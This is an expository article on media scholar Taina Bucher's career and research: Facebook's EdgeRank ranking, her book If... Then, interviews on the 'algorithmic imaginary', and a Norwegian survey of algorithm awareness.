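# Taina Bucher: career, research on algorithms and views on AI

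## Career: from Oslo to Copenhagen and back

Taina Bucher is a professor of media studies at the University of Oslo. She studies how algorithms shape social life and how people experience and explain them. Much of her work concerns Facebook. She has written two books, *If... Then: Algorithmic Power and Politics* (2018) and *Facebook* (2021). In the 2020s she has written and lectured more about artificial intelligence. In *Beyond the hype*, Bucher (2025) describes her career as built on "critical algorithm studies", the study of algorithms as a social and political matter as well as a technical one.

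### Algorithms, ranked feeds and software studies

In *If... Then*, Bucher (2018) starts by defining an algorithm as a set of coded instructions that a computer follows to perform a task. Alphabetizing a list of names takes an algorithm, and so does recommending a film, as when Netflix looks for patterns in what people have watched and suggests similar films. Bucher writes mostly about algorithms that select what to show people.

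She returns most often to Facebook's News Feed, the main page of posts, which software selects and orders for each user. It has to be selective because many users have more friends than the page has room for. Almost anything a friend does on Facebook, such as posting an update, commenting on a photo or clicking "like", can become an item in the feed. The software estimates how important each item is to the user, based partly on how close the two people seem to be and how active their connection is. It puts the highest-ranked items at the top, and the user may never see those that rank low.

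Users of a ranked feed see the order of posts but have to guess at the reasons for it. A chronological feed would also bury some posts, but anyone could work out that newer posts sit above older ones. Bucher gives the example of a concert picture she posted on Facebook. One friend saw it and asked her about the evening. Another, who checked Facebook all the time, had never seen it and wondered why. Bucher allows that such moments may be coincidence, so the story illustrates ranking but doesn't prove that it was the cause. She argues that the effect on the friendship is real either way, since one friend knew about the concert and the other did not.

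Bucher trained in software studies, a field that treats software as a cultural and political object as well as a technical one. A researcher in this field asks what counts as important in a feed, who chose that measure, and which people become easier or harder to see as a result, whereas an engineer might ask whether the feed loads quickly and whether people click on what it shows them.

### Education and the Oslo doctorate

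Bucher took a master's degree in Culture and Society at the London School of Economics and Political Science in 2007, according to her University of Oslo profile. She then began doctoral research in media studies at Oslo. During the doctorate she was a visiting scholar at New York University in 2010 and at Ryerson University in Toronto (now Toronto Metropolitan University) in 2011.

She submitted the dissertation, *Programmed sociality: A software studies perspective on social networking sites*, in May 2012. In it, she argued that the software behind such sites helps shape the social relations that run through it. Her supervisors were Anders Fagerjord, a media scholar at Oslo, and Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist who founded the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam.

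In June 2013 the dissertation won the annual award of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an international scholarly society. AoIR (2013) singled out Bucher's attention to how software influences norms and forms of social life. Her subject was close to the industry, and Lauren Sessions Goulet, whose dissertation on social network sites received one of the two honourable mentions, was by then a researcher at Facebook.

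At the time of the award, Bucher was still in Oslo, as a research fellow in the Department of Media and Communication. She had already begun publishing in journals. *Want to be on the top?*, her article on visibility in the News Feed, came out in 2012.

### Copenhagen, 2013 to 2019

Bucher moved to the University of Copenhagen in 2013 and stayed for six years, working in a field the university called Communication and IT. Her Oslo profile lists her as assistant professor there from 2013 to 2016 and associate professor from 2016 to 2019. The *Taina Bucher* page on Monoskop, a wiki for the arts and media studies, lists her as associate professor for the whole period. The profile is the better guide because it separates two posts that a short biography could easily merge. The Monoskop text also switches to the first person halfway through, so it probably derives from a short biographical note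 that Bucher wrote herself.

Bucher worked on *If... Then* during these years, writing it in Copenhagen, Oslo, Berlin and New York. In the acknowledgments, she traces the first idea to her Oslo dissertation but says it soon turned into something else entirely. She was a visiting scholar at the New School in New York in 2015, and she thanks the media scholar Shannon Mattern for hosting her sabbatical there. Oxford University Press published the book in its series on digital politics, which the political communication scholar Andrew Chadwick edits.

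Bucher reworked earlier articles for three of the book's chapters, so the book also collects much of her first decade of research. Parts of *Want to be on the top?* appear in the fourth chapter. The fifth builds on *The algorithmic imaginary*, her study of how ordinary users think about Facebook's algorithms, which was published online in 2016 and in a journal issue in 2017. The sixth adapts sections of *"Machines don't have instincts"* (2017), on computation in journalism. The book draws on much more than her dissertation, and Bucher thanks the media leaders, producers and social media users who agreed to talk to her.

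She also began her second book before leaving Denmark. Her biography page at transmediale, a Berlin festival of art and digital culture, describes her as an associate professor in Copenhagen with a book on Facebook under contract. Polity Press published the book in 2021, when she was back in Oslo.

The table below lists her books and main articles alongside her places of work. The titles up to 2022 come from the University of Oslo's list of her publications.

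| Years | Place of work | Books (in bold) and main articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Oslo, then Copenhagen | *Want to be on the top?* (2012); *A technicity of attention* (2012); *The friendship assemblage* (2013); *Objects of intense feeling* (2013) |
| 2014–2016 | Copenhagen | *About a bot* (2014); *The Networking Network* (2015); *Neither black nor box* (2016) |
| 2017–2019 | Copenhagen, until 2019 | *The algorithmic imaginary* (2017); *"Machines don't have instincts"* (2017); *The affordances of social media platforms* (2017, with Anne Helmond); ***If... Then*** (2018); *Bad Guys and Bag Ladies* (2019) |
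| 2020–2025 | Oslo | *The right-time web* (2020); *Nothing to disconnect from?* (2020); *To be or not to be algorithm aware* (2020, with Anne-Britt Gran and Peter Booth); ***Facebook*** (2021); *Facing AI* (2022); *Beyond the hype* (2025) |

### Return to Oslo

After Copenhagen, Bucher returned to the department where she had written her dissertation. It has about 45 employees and 500 active students, with roots in both the humanities and the social sciences, according to the University of Oslo's 2025 job advertisement *Doctoral Research Fellowship linked to the project "The Democracy of Silence"*.

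Bucher returned to Oslo as an associate professor. Monoskop still listed her at that rank in 2022, and the Response-ability.Tech podcast episode *The Power and Politics of Algorithmic Life* introduced her as an associate professor in screen cultures. By June 2024 the University of Oslo's staff list had her as a professor, so she was promoted sometime between 2022 and then.

In May 2026 Bucher gave a keynote lecture, *Anarchitectures of the digital*, at the Networked Learning Conference, an international conference on education and technology. At the time, her biography on the conference's page for the lecture listed her as a professor at Oslo and a principal investigator of HumAIn, the university's humanities hub for rethinking AI.

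Several other roles appear in her university profile as it stood in mid-2024, and she may have given some of them up since:

- She led Screen Cultures, which combines research and teaching within the Faculty of Humanities and has its own master's programme.
- She wrote a regular column on technology for *Morgenbladet*, a Norwegian weekly newspaper.
- She sat on the editorial boards of two academic journals, the *Journal of Communication* and *Information, Communication & Society*. The second of these had published *The algorithmic imaginary*.

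At that point she taught and supervised students in social media, digital infrastructure, science and technology studies, the cultural history of artificial intelligence and the digitalisation of the public sector.

### The Democracy of Silence

The same profile listed three research projects under way: one on users' experiences of algorithms, one on the citizen who monitors public affairs in a platform society, and an attempt to theorise "media silences and absence". Bucher's interest in silence has since grown into a group project, The Democracy of Silence, for which she is principal investigator.

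The project's members want to know what follows if silence can be a democratic value. They are responding to the common assumption that taking part in democracy means speaking up and that a silent citizen is a problem. They count many things as silence, including pauses, hesitations, gestures, withdrawal, stillness and practical knowledge that people do not put into words. NordMedia Network's *Doctoral research fellowship linked to the project The Democracy of Silence*, another copy of the 2025 advertisement, lists planned themes including "silent AI", political disaffection and the right to stay silent where speech is free. Another theme is how to design information systems that take account of silence.

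The group plans to gather evidence through workshops with technologists, public sector workers, artists, policy makers and scholars. Its core members come from four departments or faculties at Oslo: Bucher from media studies, Tone Bratteteig from informatics, Peter Edwards from musicology and Robyn Boeré from theology. The doctoral researcher was to join them for three years, with Bucher as main supervisor.

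These are aims from a recruitment notice, not results. Applications for the three-year post closed on 15 August 2025, so it would run into 2028 at the earliest, and the project is very probably still going in late 2026. Bucher's 2012 article on the News Feed had the phrase "threat of invisibility" in its subtitle, referring to people whose posts do not rank. The silence project reverses that concern by starting from the possibility that people can benefit from staying quiet.

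### Collaborators

Bucher has written most of her work alone. In the university's list of her publications from 2012 to 2022, only two of the twenty items have co-authors.

The first is *The affordances of social media platforms*, a handbook chapter she wrote with Anne Helmond, a media scholar who also studies platforms. "Affordance" is a term from psychology and design for an action that an object makes possible or encourages, such as pulling a handle. The chapter applies the idea to social media.

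The second is *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, a study based on a survey of how much Norwegians know about algorithms. Her co-authors were Anne-Britt Gran and Peter Booth. Gran, a professor at BI Norwegian Business School with a doctorate in the humanities from Oslo, led the larger project that produced the survey. According to BI's *Digitization and Diversity*, the project was about how digitization affects diversity in culture and the media. It ran from September 2015 to April 2020 and involved about twenty researchers. The partners were BI, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the National Library of Norway and the University of Copenhagen, where Bucher then worked. For the same project, Booth, Gran and others also studied the users of a digital museum, according to BI's publication list.

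The project, funded mainly by the Research Council of Norway, also helped pay for the work behind the fifth and sixth chapters of Bucher's book *If... Then*. Gran commented on the book as it developed, and BI counts it among the project's publications. Bucher therefore had a working link to Norwegian research throughout her later years in Copenhagen, well before she took up a post in Oslo again.

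Her other Norwegian connection is with Brita Ytre-Arne's group at the University of Bergen, which studies how people use media. Bucher and the group share an interest in how people experience algorithms in everyday life, though the Oslo publication list to 2022 includes nothing she and Ytre-Arne published together.

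## Readings of Facebook and a theory of algorithmic power

### Programmed sociality

Bucher had no access to the companies' code for her dissertation on the software behind social networking sites, so she worked from the sites' screens and menus, the companies' published technical documents, and her own use of the sites. She read this material closely to see what each design makes easy or hard and what it counts.

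She argued that these sites produce "programmed sociality", meaning social relations partly shaped by the software they run through. In *If... Then*, Bucher uses "to program" in a sense she traces to the computer scientist John von Neumann, "to assemble" and "to organize", and rejects the idea that code dictates what people do. Facebook's software arranges the setting in which people meet, and what people do there changes what the software shows them next.

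Friendship is her main example. Facebook asks new users to add friends straight away. It has them describe themselves in a fixed set of fields because software could not easily compare free-form descriptions. Later it reminds them of friends' birthdays, which helps them keep in touch and brings them back to the site.

Bucher read Facebook's patent applications for the reasoning behind such features. In one, the applicants explain that a "friend" need not be a friend in real life and may be a business, since the word only means a connection in the network. They also propose that when a user's profile reveals little, Facebook could choose advertisements based on the user's friends, a technique they call "guilt by association". Another application describes how to pick out a user's "top friends", for example by counting interactions over the past 30, 60 or 90 days. A third sets out a score for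 the value of a friendship, based partly on how much more the two people would use the site if they connected. Facebook could also use that score when choosing advertisements.

Aristotle thought that true friends love each other for their own sake and that nobody can have many of them. Bucher contrasts this with Facebook, where more friends means more use of the site and more advertising. The patents are strong evidence of the company's commercial reasoning, because the applicants state it openly, but weaker evidence of what Facebook ran, since companies patent many things they never build. They also can't show whether people's friendships changed. Bucher mentions one tool relevant to that question, the artist Ben Grosser's Demetricator, which hides the numbers on Facebook's pages. Grosser asked whether people would add as many friends if they couldn't see how many they had.

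### How EdgeRank worked

In *Want to be on the top?*, Bucher (2012) applied the same kind of reading to the formula that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed. Facebook named the formula EdgeRank around 2010. At the time, the feed had two versions. "Top News", the default, showed the posts that Facebook's software rated most interesting. "Most Recent" was supposed to show everything in chronological order.

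Bucher took her description of EdgeRank from a 2010 article by the technology journalist Jason Kincaid. Facebook called each status update, photo or link an "object" and each interaction with it, such as a comment or a like, an "edge". Three factors went into the score of an edge:

- **Affinity** measured how close the viewing user was to the person who posted the item. Sending private messages to a friend or often visiting the friend's profile raised it.
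- **Weight** depended on the type of interaction. Bucher assumed that a comment counted for more than a like, because it takes more effort.
- **Time decay** lowered the score as the edge got older.

The formula multiplied the three factors for each edge and added up the results:

Score of an item = sum, over all its edges, of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Suppose Kari opens Facebook and there is room for two of three posts. In this example, which uses invented figures, posting counts as an edge with a weight of 1, and a comment has a weight of 2.

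| Post | Affinity with Kari | Edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ola's photo, five hours old | 0.8 | Posting: 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40; a comment one hour ago: 0.8 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.44 | 1.84 |
| Nina's update, five hours old | 0.6 | Posting: 0.6 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Per's update, just posted | 0.2 | Posting: 0.2 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Kari sees Ola's photo and Nina's update. She misses Per's update, although it is the newest and would come first in a chronological feed. If someone comments on Per's update, it gains 0.2 × 2 × 1.0 = 0.40 and rises to 0.60, above Nina's.

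The example also shows a circularity that Bucher pointed out. Kari can only like or comment on posts she sees. While Per's posts stay hidden, she has few chances to interact with him, so his affinity score with her stays low and his next post has the same disadvantage.

### Counting what the feed left out

In March and April 2011, Bucher compared the two versions of her own feed. A couple of times a week, she took screenshots of everything in Top News, then counted the posts in Most Recent by hand, back to the time of the oldest story in Top News.

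On one randomly selected day in April, Most Recent held 280 stories and Top News held 45, or 16 percent as many. Some of the 45 were items that Facebook had put together itself, such as "X commented on Y's photo", which never appeared in Most Recent. Excluding these, Bucher estimated that 12 percent of the stories in Most Recent had made it into Top News, which implies that about 11 of the 45 were Facebook's own items. Such items made up a third of Top News on average over the two months, so the share of stories that made it in on a typical day may have been below 12 percent. Stories from the last three hours had a much better chance of appearing, at 40 to 50 percent.

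She also looked at what kinds of posts appeared in Top News. In a sample of 42 posts, 11 came from Pages, the profiles that businesses and other organizations keep on Facebook. Only three of the posts by friends had no likes or comments. Bucher concluded that the ranking favoured posts that other people had already reacted to.

The count is good evidence that Top News left out most of what Bucher's friends posted. The evidence that popularity affected the ranking is less convincing, because posts near the top get more readers and therefore more likes. A feed could fill with well-liked posts even if likes had no effect on the ranking. A stronger test would compare the share of posts without likes or comments in Top News with the share in Most Recent.

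The baseline may also have been incomplete. In February 2011, shortly before Bucher started counting, Facebook changed the default setting of Most Recent, without notifying users, to show only the friends and pages that a user interacted with most. The 280 stories are therefore a full count only if Bucher's feed was on the unfiltered setting. Otherwise, Top News left out even more than she estimated.

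Bucher wrote that the exact percentage remained obscure, partly because Top News changed with how often she visited the site. She had used only her own profile and suggested that others repeat the exercise with many profiles. A blog post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, omitted some of these caveats and presented the 12 percent as the chance that a person's post would reach Top News, as if the figure applied to Facebook users in general.

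### The threat of invisibility

Bucher used EdgeRank to rethink a theory of surveillance. In *Discipline and Punish*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault discussed the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison with a watchtower in the middle. The prisoners cannot tell whether a guard is watching them, so they behave as if one always is. Scholars have often applied this model to digital technology, treating companies or governments as the guards.

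Bucher argued that the News Feed reverses the Panopticon, where every prisoner is equally exposed and would rather not be. On Facebook, visibility is scarce and unevenly distributed, and users want it. The threat they face is "the possibility of constantly disappearing".

Bucher kept Foucault's idea of discipline as a form of power that gets people to regulate their own behaviour. A user who doesn't take part drops out of sight, which works as a punishment. The feed is also full of posts with many likes and comments, so constant participation looks normal. Popular posts get more exposure and become more popular. She thought all of this trains people to keep posting, liking and commenting.

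Her best evidence for the threat was about businesses. Marketers were already selling advice on "News Feed Optimization", and when Bucher searched Google for "EdgeRank", nearly all of the first twenty results came from marketing or e-commerce firms. She acknowledged that many ordinary users might not know about the ranking. Such users may still notice that nobody responds to them, but the article has no data on whether users felt threatened or changed what they posted. Bucher later studied that question through interviews.

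The reversal of Foucault is also partial. To calculate affinity, Facebook had to record whom people wrote to and whose profiles they visited, so even users whom their friends rarely saw were still fully visible to the company.

EdgeRank is now obsolete. In 2013 Facebook changed the ranking so that posts a user had not scrolled down to could reappear near the top if they were still getting many likes and comments, according to the Maclean's article *What the Facebook Google and Twitter algorithms hide from you*. By 2016 the technology reporter Will Oremus was describing the feed's algorithm as a collection of hundreds of smaller ones. In 2023 Facebook's parent company, Meta, explained publicly that its software gathers the available posts, predicts how likely the user is to do things such as comment or share, and combines the predictions into a score. The feed also includes recommended posts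 from accounts the user does not follow, so friends' posts now compete with strangers' posts for space. The three-factor formula is a poor guide to this system, but Bucher's point about scarcity still applies.

### *If... Then*: when algorithms matter

By 2018 Bucher had moved from a single formula to algorithms in general. Early in *If... Then*, she says she is "not going to argue that algorithms have power". She means that power comes from how code, users, engineers and companies act on each other, and from what people claim about algorithms, rather than from the code itself. When she calls algorithms political, she means that ranking makes some things prominent in people's lives and pushes others out of view, not that algorithms involve elections or parties.

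She starts by questioning whether a large platform has a single algorithm. In the book's second chapter, *The Multiplicity of Algorithms*, Bucher (2018) treats algorithms as social and cultural as well as technical. Even the technical part is hard to define. In the third chapter, she cites two Netflix managers who listed at least eight algorithms behind the service's recommendations. Netflix also tests changes on separate groups of users, often with five to ten versions running for two to six months, so two subscribers may be using different systems at the same time. Bucher concludes that researchers learn more by asking when an algorithm makes a difference, and to whom, than by asking what it is.

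Her main illustration is a dispute from 2016. Facebook's "Trending" section then listed news topics that were popular on the site. In May the technology site Gizmodo reported that human editors helped produce the list. Facebook had hired journalism graduates to approve the topics its software proposed and to write short descriptions of them. The editors tended to lean left, and critics said the selection reflected this. John Thune, a Republican senator, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether the editors had manipulated the list. Facebook later dismissed 26 of the graduates and announced a more automated process, though it kept some people involved.

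Bucher thinks both sides were wrong to assume that the bias had to be either in the software or in the editors, because neither worked alone. The software relied on what users clicked and shared. The editors followed written guidelines, under which they judged whether a topic was a major story by how many of ten listed news outlets had it on their front pages. Facebook's managers and engineers also influenced the result.

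She also noticed a double standard. People objected when Facebook used human editors to select news, but they also objected when news organizations used algorithms to do it. In the Trending dispute, people came to associate the algorithm with neutrality and the editors with bias. Bucher argues that algorithms aren't inherently neutral, nor people inherently biased. She thinks researchers should study when people hold an algorithm responsible and who benefits. Facebook had an obvious interest in shifting responsibility to the algorithm, since leaving more of the selection to software made the list look more neutral, even though people had designed the software.

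The sociologist Mark Carrigan quotes Bucher's discussion of this dispute at length in *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality*. The reason, given in his title, is that people's assumptions about what can act affect where they look for causes. Diggit Magazine's *Taina Bucher on algorithmic power, politics and sociality* is also favourable to the book, and credits Bucher with showing that algorithms are more than code and mathematics and that they help construct reality by determining which posts people see.

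But spreading agency this widely makes it harder to say who should be held responsible for a bad result. Bucher is right that no single actor produced the Trending list. Still, someone at Facebook chose those ten outlets and could have chosen others. A regulator would want to know who made that decision and whether it skewed the list. Bucher's approach helps to find such decisions because it covers guidelines and working practices as well as code, but it does not show how to divide responsibility among the people who made them.

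### The black box and the limits of reading from outside

The most obvious objection to Bucher's method is that she never saw the code. One person's feed and a set of public documents can show that a ranking leaves things out, but not how the ranking works, because several formulas could have produced the 45 stories in her Top News.

Bucher replies that people worry too much about seeing inside algorithms. Critics often describe algorithms as "black boxes", devices whose inputs and outputs are known but whose workings are hidden. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, for instance, has called for outside auditors to inspect them. In *Neither black nor box* (2016), Bucher argued that the metaphor distracts from more pressing questions. She developed the argument in *If... Then*, calling the black box "something of a red herring".

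Bucher has two main objections to calling algorithms black boxes. They are not boxes, because they are parts of large systems that change all the time and depend on what users do. They are also less black than people say, because engineers know the general principles of machine learning well, even though it may be impossible to explain why a system gave a particular result. No single engineer understands all of a large platform's software, and Bucher compares this to understanding how the University of Copenhagen works. She adds that ignorance can be useful to companies, because nobody can be blamed for what a system does if nobody can know how it works.

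Reading an algorithm's source code does not always resolve a dispute about it. In September 2016 the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* and the prime minister, Erna Solberg, accused Facebook's algorithms of censoring "Terror of War", the prize-winning photograph of a naked girl. Bucher points out that a system for removing nudity had done what it was supposed to do. The critics had expected it to recognize a famous picture, and reading the code would not have shown whether that expectation was reasonable.

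In place of opening the box, she proposes three ways of studying algorithms:

- Researchers can experiment with a system's inputs and outputs and read the patents, press releases and conference papers around it. She calls this "technography", by analogy with ethnography.
- They can ask people how they experience algorithms in daily life.
- They can study particular situations in which people come to treat something as the work of an algorithm, as in the Trending dispute.

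This is a good defence of studying algorithms without the code, but a less successful answer to the original objection. Researchers who test inputs and outputs still treat the system as a black box, which some scholars think adds to its mystery. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, endorses an argument that such audits help make algorithms secret, because they start from the assumption that nobody can know what is inside. Bucher doesn't reject audits, and she calls efforts to detect discrimination with them admirable.

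The reply leaves open why software reaches a particular decision. In Bucher's example, a credit card company blocks a purchase as suspicious and can't explain why. She suggests asking what such decisions do to people and what kind of world they help to create, rather than only why the software made this one. Those are worthwhile questions for a media scholar, but the cardholder still wants to know why the purchase was blocked, and so would a court hearing a discrimination case. Finding out may require access to data or the code, or tests on many accounts.

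### Affordances, timing and the book *Facebook*

Bucher's other theoretical work from these years focuses on platform design. In their handbook chapter on affordances (what a design lets people do), she and Anne Helmond discuss Twitter's 2015 decision to replace its star-shaped "favorite" button with a heart-shaped "like" button. They argue that one button offers different things to different groups. Users can express approval with it, advertisers can use the resulting data, and developers can build the count into other products. Users also make things possible for the platform, because their clicks give it something to rank and sell.

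*The right-time web* (2020) examines time in algorithmic media. A ranked feed may hold a post back for hours and show it when the software predicts that the user will care, even though people often describe social media as "real-time". Bucher calls this pattern the "kairologic" of algorithmic media, from the Greek *kairos*, the opportune moment, as opposed to *chronos*, time as a clock measures it. The difference between Top News and Most Recent in 2011 was an early case. The term also came up in her interview with DigiLabour, a Brazilian site.

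Her second book, *Facebook* (2021), is about the company and the platform as a whole. Bucher argues that Facebook has outgrown categories such as "social network" and "social media platform", and that relying on them leads people to misjudge its power. Facebook is also an advertising business and infrastructure that other businesses and organizations depend on. She sums this up as "Facebook is Facebook". The phrase captures how much the company had come to do, but treating Facebook as its own category makes it harder for regulators and researchers, who need shared categories, to compare it with its competitors.

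## Interviews and surveys: how people experience algorithms

### Finding people through their tweets

In her 2012 article on the News Feed, Bucher described a threat of invisibility but had no evidence that users felt it. Two years later she began asking users. *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016) examines when people become aware of Facebook's algorithm, how they make sense of it and whether knowing about it changes how they use the site.

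Bucher found her participants on Twitter. Between October 2014 and June 2015 she searched the site every few weeks for "Facebook algorithm" and for "algorithm" together with words such as "weird", "creepy" or "great". She skipped tweets that looked like marketing and wrote to 47 people who had recently tweeted about the Facebook algorithm, and 25 agreed to take part. She interviewed them by email, asking each person three or four questions, because she wanted quick answers while they still remembered what had happened. She asked what had led to the tweet, how they thought the algorithm worked, and whether their awareness of it had affected how they used Facebook.

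At least 13 of the 25 were in their twenties, and 19 lived in the United States or Canada. The version of the study in *If... Then* draws on 35 interviews, so Bucher appears to have added ten for the book.

Everyone she contacted had already noticed the algorithm and cared enough to tweet about it. Some of her search terms also expressed strong reactions, so the participants' feelings are a poor guide to those of Facebook users in general. Bucher cites two studies that recruited people differently, and their results seem to conflict. Eslami and colleagues (2015) found that 62.5 percent of the 40 Facebook users they studied did not know that Facebook filtered their feeds. Rader and Gray (2015) found that 75 percent of the 464 people they surveyed did not think they saw everything their friends posted. The difference in questions may explain part of the gap, since a person can notice that posts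 are missing without knowing that software left them out.

### The moments when people noticed

Bucher was more interested in how people came to notice the algorithm than in how many knew about it. She sorted their stories into six kinds of situation. Some people saw how Facebook had classified them, and some saw an advertisement that matched what they were doing at that moment. Others were annoyed by a wrong guess, got no response to a post, came across a painful reminder, or realized that a friend had disappeared from their feed.

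Jessa, a journalist in her twenties, had been sleeping on a slowly deflating air mattress in a New York sublet when an advertisement for air mattresses appeared in her feed. Her boyfriend had been looking at mattresses on Amazon. Bucher acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence. After Kayla, a 23-year-old student, searched online for nursery decorations to give at a baby shower, Facebook suggested pregnancy apps and dating apps side by side. She tweeted that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight".

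Lena, a graduate student in New York who voted for the Democrats, complained that her feed was full of conservative posts and celebrity gossip. Facebook also suggested that she "poke" (send a nudge to) an ex-boyfriend whose posts she had hidden. She had added most of her Facebook friends while at high school in rural Texas, and she accepted that her feed was partly her own doing, but she still thought the algorithm should do better. Bucher noticed that Lena, like many of the others whose stories she collected, discovered what she expected of the algorithm when it did something else.

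Michael, a 21-year-old musician, had a detailed theory of how to get his Facebook posts seen. He believed that few people would see a post that got no likes, comments or shares in its first ten minutes or so. When he released an album, he picked the day carefully and used phrases such as "this is amazing!" The post brought 35 plays and no downloads, and he tweeted his frustration with the algorithm. The algorithm may have been at fault, but perhaps few of his friends wanted to hear the album. Like most of the stories, his is better evidence of how he explained the result than of what Facebook did.

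Two of the situations concerned other people. Rachel, a journalist, had forgotten that a friend from high school was on Facebook until the friend liked one of her posts. She tweeted that the algorithm "wrecks friendship". Albert, who worked in advertising, was reacting to a news story about Eric Meyer. Facebook had shown Meyer a cheerful review of his year that included a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. Albert thought a person would have left the picture out, no matter how much attention the original post had received. Another participant, Richard, left Facebook because of the incident.

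### The algorithmic imaginary and its two claims

Bucher calls what these people had in common the algorithmic imaginary. She defines it as people's ideas of what algorithms are, how they work and how they ought to be, together with what these ideas make possible. The term covers both true and false ideas. Even if Michael's theory was entirely wrong, it affected when he posted and how he felt when nobody answered.

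The concept combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that people's beliefs about algorithms change how they feel and act. The interviews support this fairly well. Most participants had experimented with the algorithm in some way. Kate, who ran a Facebook page for parents in her neighbourhood, said she had completely changed how she shared information to suit it. Nora, a Canadian student, posted late on weekday evenings, avoided Fridays and kept other people out of her profile pictures. Jessa instead tried to confuse the algorithm by liking contradictory things. These are self-reports that Bucher did not check against the participants' earlier posts, but they are specific and numerous.

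The other claim is that these actions feed back into the algorithm and help to shape it. Lucas, a 25-year-old quality assurance engineer, gave Bucher the clearest example. He knew about EdgeRank and believed that it gave a post points when he reacted to it. The loop would run as follows:

1. A friend posts about something the friend is passionate about.
2. Lucas goes out of his way to like it and comment on it, because he wants more people to see it.
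3. Facebook's software counts his reactions as signs of interest and shows the post to more of the friend's contacts.
4. Some of them react too, which gives the software more data.
5. Software that learns from such data adjusts its predictions about what people will respond to.

Lucas's own account covers the first two steps, and the next two fit what Facebook has disclosed about its ranking. If the loop stopped there, he would have changed what some people saw but not the rules for ranking posts. Bucher's claim that users help to mould the algorithm itself depends on the fifth step, for which she has no measurements. She relies on the general point that machine learning systems change with the data they receive, and on Rader and Gray's argument that users' beliefs matter in a system with feedback.

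The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. One person's comments are a tiny part of Facebook's data, and if some users try to help the algorithm while others try to mislead it, their efforts may partly cancel out. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare how the system ranks posts before and after many people change their behaviour for the same reason. Facebook could do this far more easily than an outside scholar.

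### How it differs from a folk theory

Researchers who study how people use computers had a similar concept, the folk theory, which DeVito and colleagues (2017) define as an intuitive, informal theory that someone develops to explain what a technological system does. Michael's ten-minute rule is an example. The algorithmic imaginary would also include his frustration, his sense of what Facebook owed him and the changes he made to his posts.

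Folk theories are easier to study because each is a claim about how a system works. Researchers can list them, count how many people hold each one and compare them with what engineers know. Eslami and colleagues (2016) identified ten folk theories about how feeds work. A researcher cannot test an algorithmic imaginary in the same way, because hopes and feelings are neither correct nor incorrect. But a researcher who studied only folk theories could miss almost all of Kayla's story. She told Bucher that she had "no idea what the algorithm is". She was bothered by how it had classified her, and a more accurate explanation of targeted advertising would probably not have helped.

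The word "imaginary" also suggests something a group shares, whereas Bucher mostly describes individuals. The sociologist Angèle Christin (2017) extended the concept to groups by comparing web journalists with legal professionals. She found that each profession had its own ways of thinking about algorithms, which were closely tied to its criticism of them and resistance to them.

### What editors said about machines and news

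Unlike Facebook's users, who have to guess what its algorithm does, news organizations can decide what to do with their own algorithms. For *‘Machines don’t have instincts’*, Bucher (2017) interviewed key managers, editors and developers at Scandinavian news organizations to find out what they meant by "the computational" in journalism. For *Programming the News*, the related chapter in *If... Then* (2018), she combined 20 interviews with field observations at major news organizations in the region.

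She identified three broad claims in what they told her. The first, which gave the article its title, was that machines don't have instincts, so they lack something journalists rely on when they judge the news. The second was that democracy can never be personalized. Editors have reason to worry about personalization, since a newspaper that gives every reader a different selection no longer gives citizens the same news to discuss. The third was that journalists should use computation to think with, rather than to simulate what they do.

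Bucher concluded that the line between what can and cannot be calculated is social, cultural, political and economic as well as technical. For example, developers can build a personalized front page, but whether a newspaper should have one depends on what its editors think the newspaper is for and on how it makes money.

People who make a living from news judgement have an interest in saying that machines lack it, so the interviews are better evidence of how the profession saw itself than of what software could do. Norwegian news outlets have since moved towards personalization. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford reports that the publisher Amedia won an award for its personalized newspaper content, and that the news agency NTB published a story about a telecom security threat based on an AI-generated summary full of mistakes. An editor who told Bucher that machines lack instincts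 would probably feel vindicated by the NTB story, though the agency's staff also failed to catch the mistakes.

### A survey of Norwegian internet users

In *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher (2020) studied how awareness of algorithms is distributed across a whole population, which 25 interviews could not show. They surveyed 1,624 people in Norway through an online panel in October and November 2018, and weighted the answers by gender, age, education and region to match the population. In *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"), Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) compared the results with those of a 2016 survey of 1,558 people.

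The respondents rated their own awareness that algorithms are used to present recommendations (on Spotify or YouTube, for example), advertisements and content such as social media feeds. In 2018, only 12 percent reported high or very high awareness, and 21 percent reported low awareness. Another 41 percent reported none, down from 58 percent two years earlier. Gran and colleagues could not explain such a large drop with their data. They suggested that the EU's new privacy rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, both in the news in 2018, might have drawn attention to the subject, or that people were using more digital services.

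In 2018, 60 percent of people aged 50 or over reported no awareness of algorithms, compared with 26 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 27 percent of those aged 15 to 29. Among people without higher education, 46 percent reported no awareness. The figure was 24 percent among those with a long university education, although 44 percent of that group reported either no awareness or low awareness. Women were more likely than men to report no awareness, at 48 percent compared with 34 percent, and this gap had widened since 2016.

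Gran and colleagues then asked people with some knowledge of algorithms what they thought of different uses. Recommendations were the most popular, with 40 percent of respondents positive and 24 percent negative. For both advertisements and feeds, more than 40 percent were negative and fewer than 20 percent positive. These figures appear to cover the 626 people who reported more than low awareness.

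The researchers also ran a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, on the 964 respondents who reported at least low awareness. It produced five types, and the researchers added a sixth for respondents who reported no awareness.

| Type | Share of sample | Average age | Reported awareness | Attitude to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 41% | 53 | None | Not asked |
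| Uncertain | 12% | 41 | Mostly low | Neutral to positive on recommendations, otherwise neutral |
| Affirmative | 12% | 34 | Mostly some or high | Mostly positive |
| Neutral | 11% | 39 | Some | Neutral |
| Sceptic | 14% | 45 | Low or some | Mostly negative, with many "don't know" answers |
| Critical | 10% | 39 | High or very high | Negative, above all about advertisements (88%) |

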